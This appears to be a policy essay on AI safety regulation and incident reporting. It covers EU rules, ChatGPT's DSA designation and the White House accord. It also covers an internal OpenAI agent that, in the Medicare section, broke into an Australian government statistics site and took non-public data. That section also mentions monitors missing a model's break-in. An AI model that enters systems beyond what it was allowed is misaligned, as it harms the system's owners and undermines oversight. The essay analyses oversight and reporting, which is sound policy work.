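The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

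The strictest of these duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

A code of practice for the EU's AI Act, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day deadline covers the theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only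 the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code also requires companies to assess "harmful manipulation", meaning the use of a model to persuade or deceive large numbers of people. This is the closest the AI safety laws come to addressing elections. The code may also explain why the framework Anthropic wrote for regulators covers harmful manipulation and cyberattacks, while its voluntary policy currently sets thresholds for neither.

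Most of what companies write under the code goes to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only where needed to deal with the risks. California relies on publication, so anyone can criticise a weak framework, but no official has to approve it. The AI Office can read much more, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it reads carefully or objects when it should.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

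On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms. It was the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million.

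OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must identify the risks its service creates for society, take reasonable steps against them, set up an independent compliance team and submit to an audit every year. The law explicitly covers risks to elections, so OpenAI must formally assess how ChatGPT might harm an election and have an outside auditor check the assessment, which no American law requires.

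The assessment may not cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web, even though chatbots' answers about voting tend to be worse when they cite no sources. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation doesn't clearly separate the search function from the rest. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They argue that ordinary chat could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

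The DSA also lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society, and lets others, including people at nonprofits, collect whatever is publicly accessible on the service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the law to examine whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A similar project could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT searches before answering a question about voting, which only OpenAI can now measure on real traffic. OpenAI must also publish a searchable archive of the adverts it shows in ChatGPT.

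A company can withhold its risk assessment from the public until it publishes the first yearly audit. OpenAI's may therefore not appear until 2028, after France's presidential election in April 2027.

### Brazil

Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes from campaigns in 2024 and required labels on other campaign material made with AI. These rules apply to honest campaigns as well as fraudsters, unlike most developers' usage policies. OpenAI has published an election compliance plan for Brazil on its transparency page, under the heading "Brazil Regulation". The page has no equivalent for the US, where OpenAI describes its election measures in blog posts. A compliance plan is more useful to a regulator than a blog post because the regulator can use it to compare the company's conduct with specific duties.

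### The White House accord and the G7 reports

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

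The companies must choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. This order is awkward but needn't do much harm, since the auditors could spend that month learning how each company works. The scope of the audits matters more, and it is still unknown. An audit could check whether a company has a safety team and keeps proper records, or it could test whether a thief can reach the model's weights. The deadlines don't settle whether audits will cover abuse monitoring or election safeguards.

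The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct since 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to take part. Because everyone answers the same questions, a reader can see that one company describes its insider-threat programme while another skips the subject. But the OECD doesn't check the answers, so the scheme mainly makes companies' claims easier to compare.

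### What companies publish by choice

Anthropic publishes system cards with each new family of models and a risk report every three to six months. A system card describes one model and is often published the day that model is released. The risk reports cover Anthropic's models as a group and explain why the company thinks it can keep developing and selling them. Risk reports are more useful for judging a company's decisions because they have to connect the test results to a conclusion that readers can dispute.

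Companies publish much of the best evidence about election misuse and banned accounts voluntarily, including OpenAI's threat reports and Anthropic's refusal tests. A company can therefore leave out a bad result, or change what it counts, as Anthropic did with its child-safety figures. SB 53's ban on misleading statements wouldn't prevent this, since it covers only statements about catastrophic risks and the developer's framework.

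AI companies seem to have been disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an independent scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the researchers added new questions and several companies. In 2025, IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release.

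In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers did worse. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it has an interest in low grades, but a panel of outside experts awards them.

A company earns points on the transparency index for publishing a figure, whether or not anyone has checked it, so a high score doesn't mean the company's statements are true. IBM's score also shows that openness is easier for a company with fewer secrets that a rival or a spy would want, since IBM doesn't build the most capable models. Close readings of a single safety framework, such as GovAI's review of Google DeepMind's, are more informative than a score.

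### An agent in the Medicare portal

In the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for the company's internal work. It lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from a government health institute, it broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of official emails and texts to reconstruct what followed.

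OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability" that let OpenAI's model run instructions on the server without a password, read parts of program files and create a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information.

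The email went to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff first saw it the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. They did not inform the prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinator until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

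OpenAI took 54 days to record the break-in and another 29 to tell the agency. The table shows when a report would have been due under each deadline, counting from 12 August.

| Rule | Report due | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | No, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | No, it was not yet in force |
| EU code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful, because the agent was internal and the victim was outside the EU |

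Even a report under the EU's code would have gone to EU regulators, not the Australian government. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nothing published about the Medicare case suggests that it met that condition.

Australia's privacy law makes an organisation report serious breaches of personal information that it holds, so any duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, the victim, rather than the AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). No existing rule seems to have required earlier notice.

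OpenAI had good reason to tell the agency anyway. The route the agent used to get in required no account, so a criminal could have found and used it too. It stayed open for at least four weeks after OpenAI recorded it. In *How we will do better for Australia*, OpenAI (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and conceded that it should have handled its response better. It told a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

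### What a better reporting rule would need

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Australian prime minister's department, recommends considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety problems such as "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. It intends to introduce a bill in 2027 and create a regulator that could penalise companies for reporting late or refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would support mandatory reporting.

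A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have removed at most 29 of the 83 days in the Medicare case, because the rest passed before the company noticed. A law that punishes late reports but not poor monitoring also gives companies a reason not to look, since the deadline doesn't start until they find something. A better rule would also require developers to keep records of what their agents do online and to review those records promptly.

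The definition of an incident is just as important. California's is so narrow that it misses a break-in at a government website. A definition based on "misaligned behaviour" could cover even an agent that ignores an instruction about file names. If one run in a million went wrong in some small way, a company would have to file 1,000 reports for every billion runs, and the regulator could be swamped, as NCMEC was by Amazon's reports. A sensible trigger would be an agent entering or changing somebody else's system without permission. That covers the Medicare and Hugging Face cases and is fairly easy to recognise afterwards.

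The rule should also specify whom companies must tell, because they can't fix delays within government. OpenAI's email went unread in a public inbox for a day and a half, and a government without a clear procedure took another week to pass the news to its own leaders.

Criminal law is another option, but it fits these cases badly. Hacking laws usually punish people who mean to break in, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. His government's review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what anyone at the company intended, but courts would have to decide which steps were reasonable in a field where the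 standard precautions change every few months.

### How much should stay secret?

Published safety reports can also help attackers. Other developers needed to know that Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors would have missed a break-in by one of its models, but explaining why also gives a hint to anyone trying to fool such a monitor. Confidentiality may also make companies more honest, since engineers will write more frankly about a failure if their account won't be made public.

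California's law accepts much of this argument. Companies may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. This is a reasonable compromise, but the law doesn't require anyone to compare the published version with the original. A company could hide an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret, and probably nobody would find out unless an employee complained or the attorney general sued.

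The case for outside checks is that companies' own accounts have often left out important information. Outside testers found problems that had not shown up in OpenAI's report on Astra or Anthropic's test of Claude's election searches. The companies did not have to lie for this to happen, because they chose what to measure and readers could not know what a different test would have found.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because attackers and the public mostly need different facts. A thief wants to know which filter failed and how, while voters, customers and governments need to know that something failed, when, for how long and whom it affected. In the Medicare case, the agency still had a vulnerability to fix, which was a good reason to keep the method secret until the fix was made and the best reason to tell the agency immediately.

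Some claims can't be checked in public, such as whether a company's model weights are safe from a foreign state. Someone with full access has to inspect the defences and publish a conclusion without the details. The parliamentary inquiry in Australia went furthest, recommending that the government place independent experts inside the leading companies to report what they find. Auditors paid by the company, as under the White House accord, are easier to arrange but have a reason to please their client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and regulators control it by licensing them and inspecting their work. No comparable system exists yet for AI, and the Australian Computer Society has asked where people with the necessary skills will come from.

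Governments also have reasons to keep quiet that have little to do with attackers. In the Australian emails, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. In November, the government released its review's recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The detailed timeline of who knew what became public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents.
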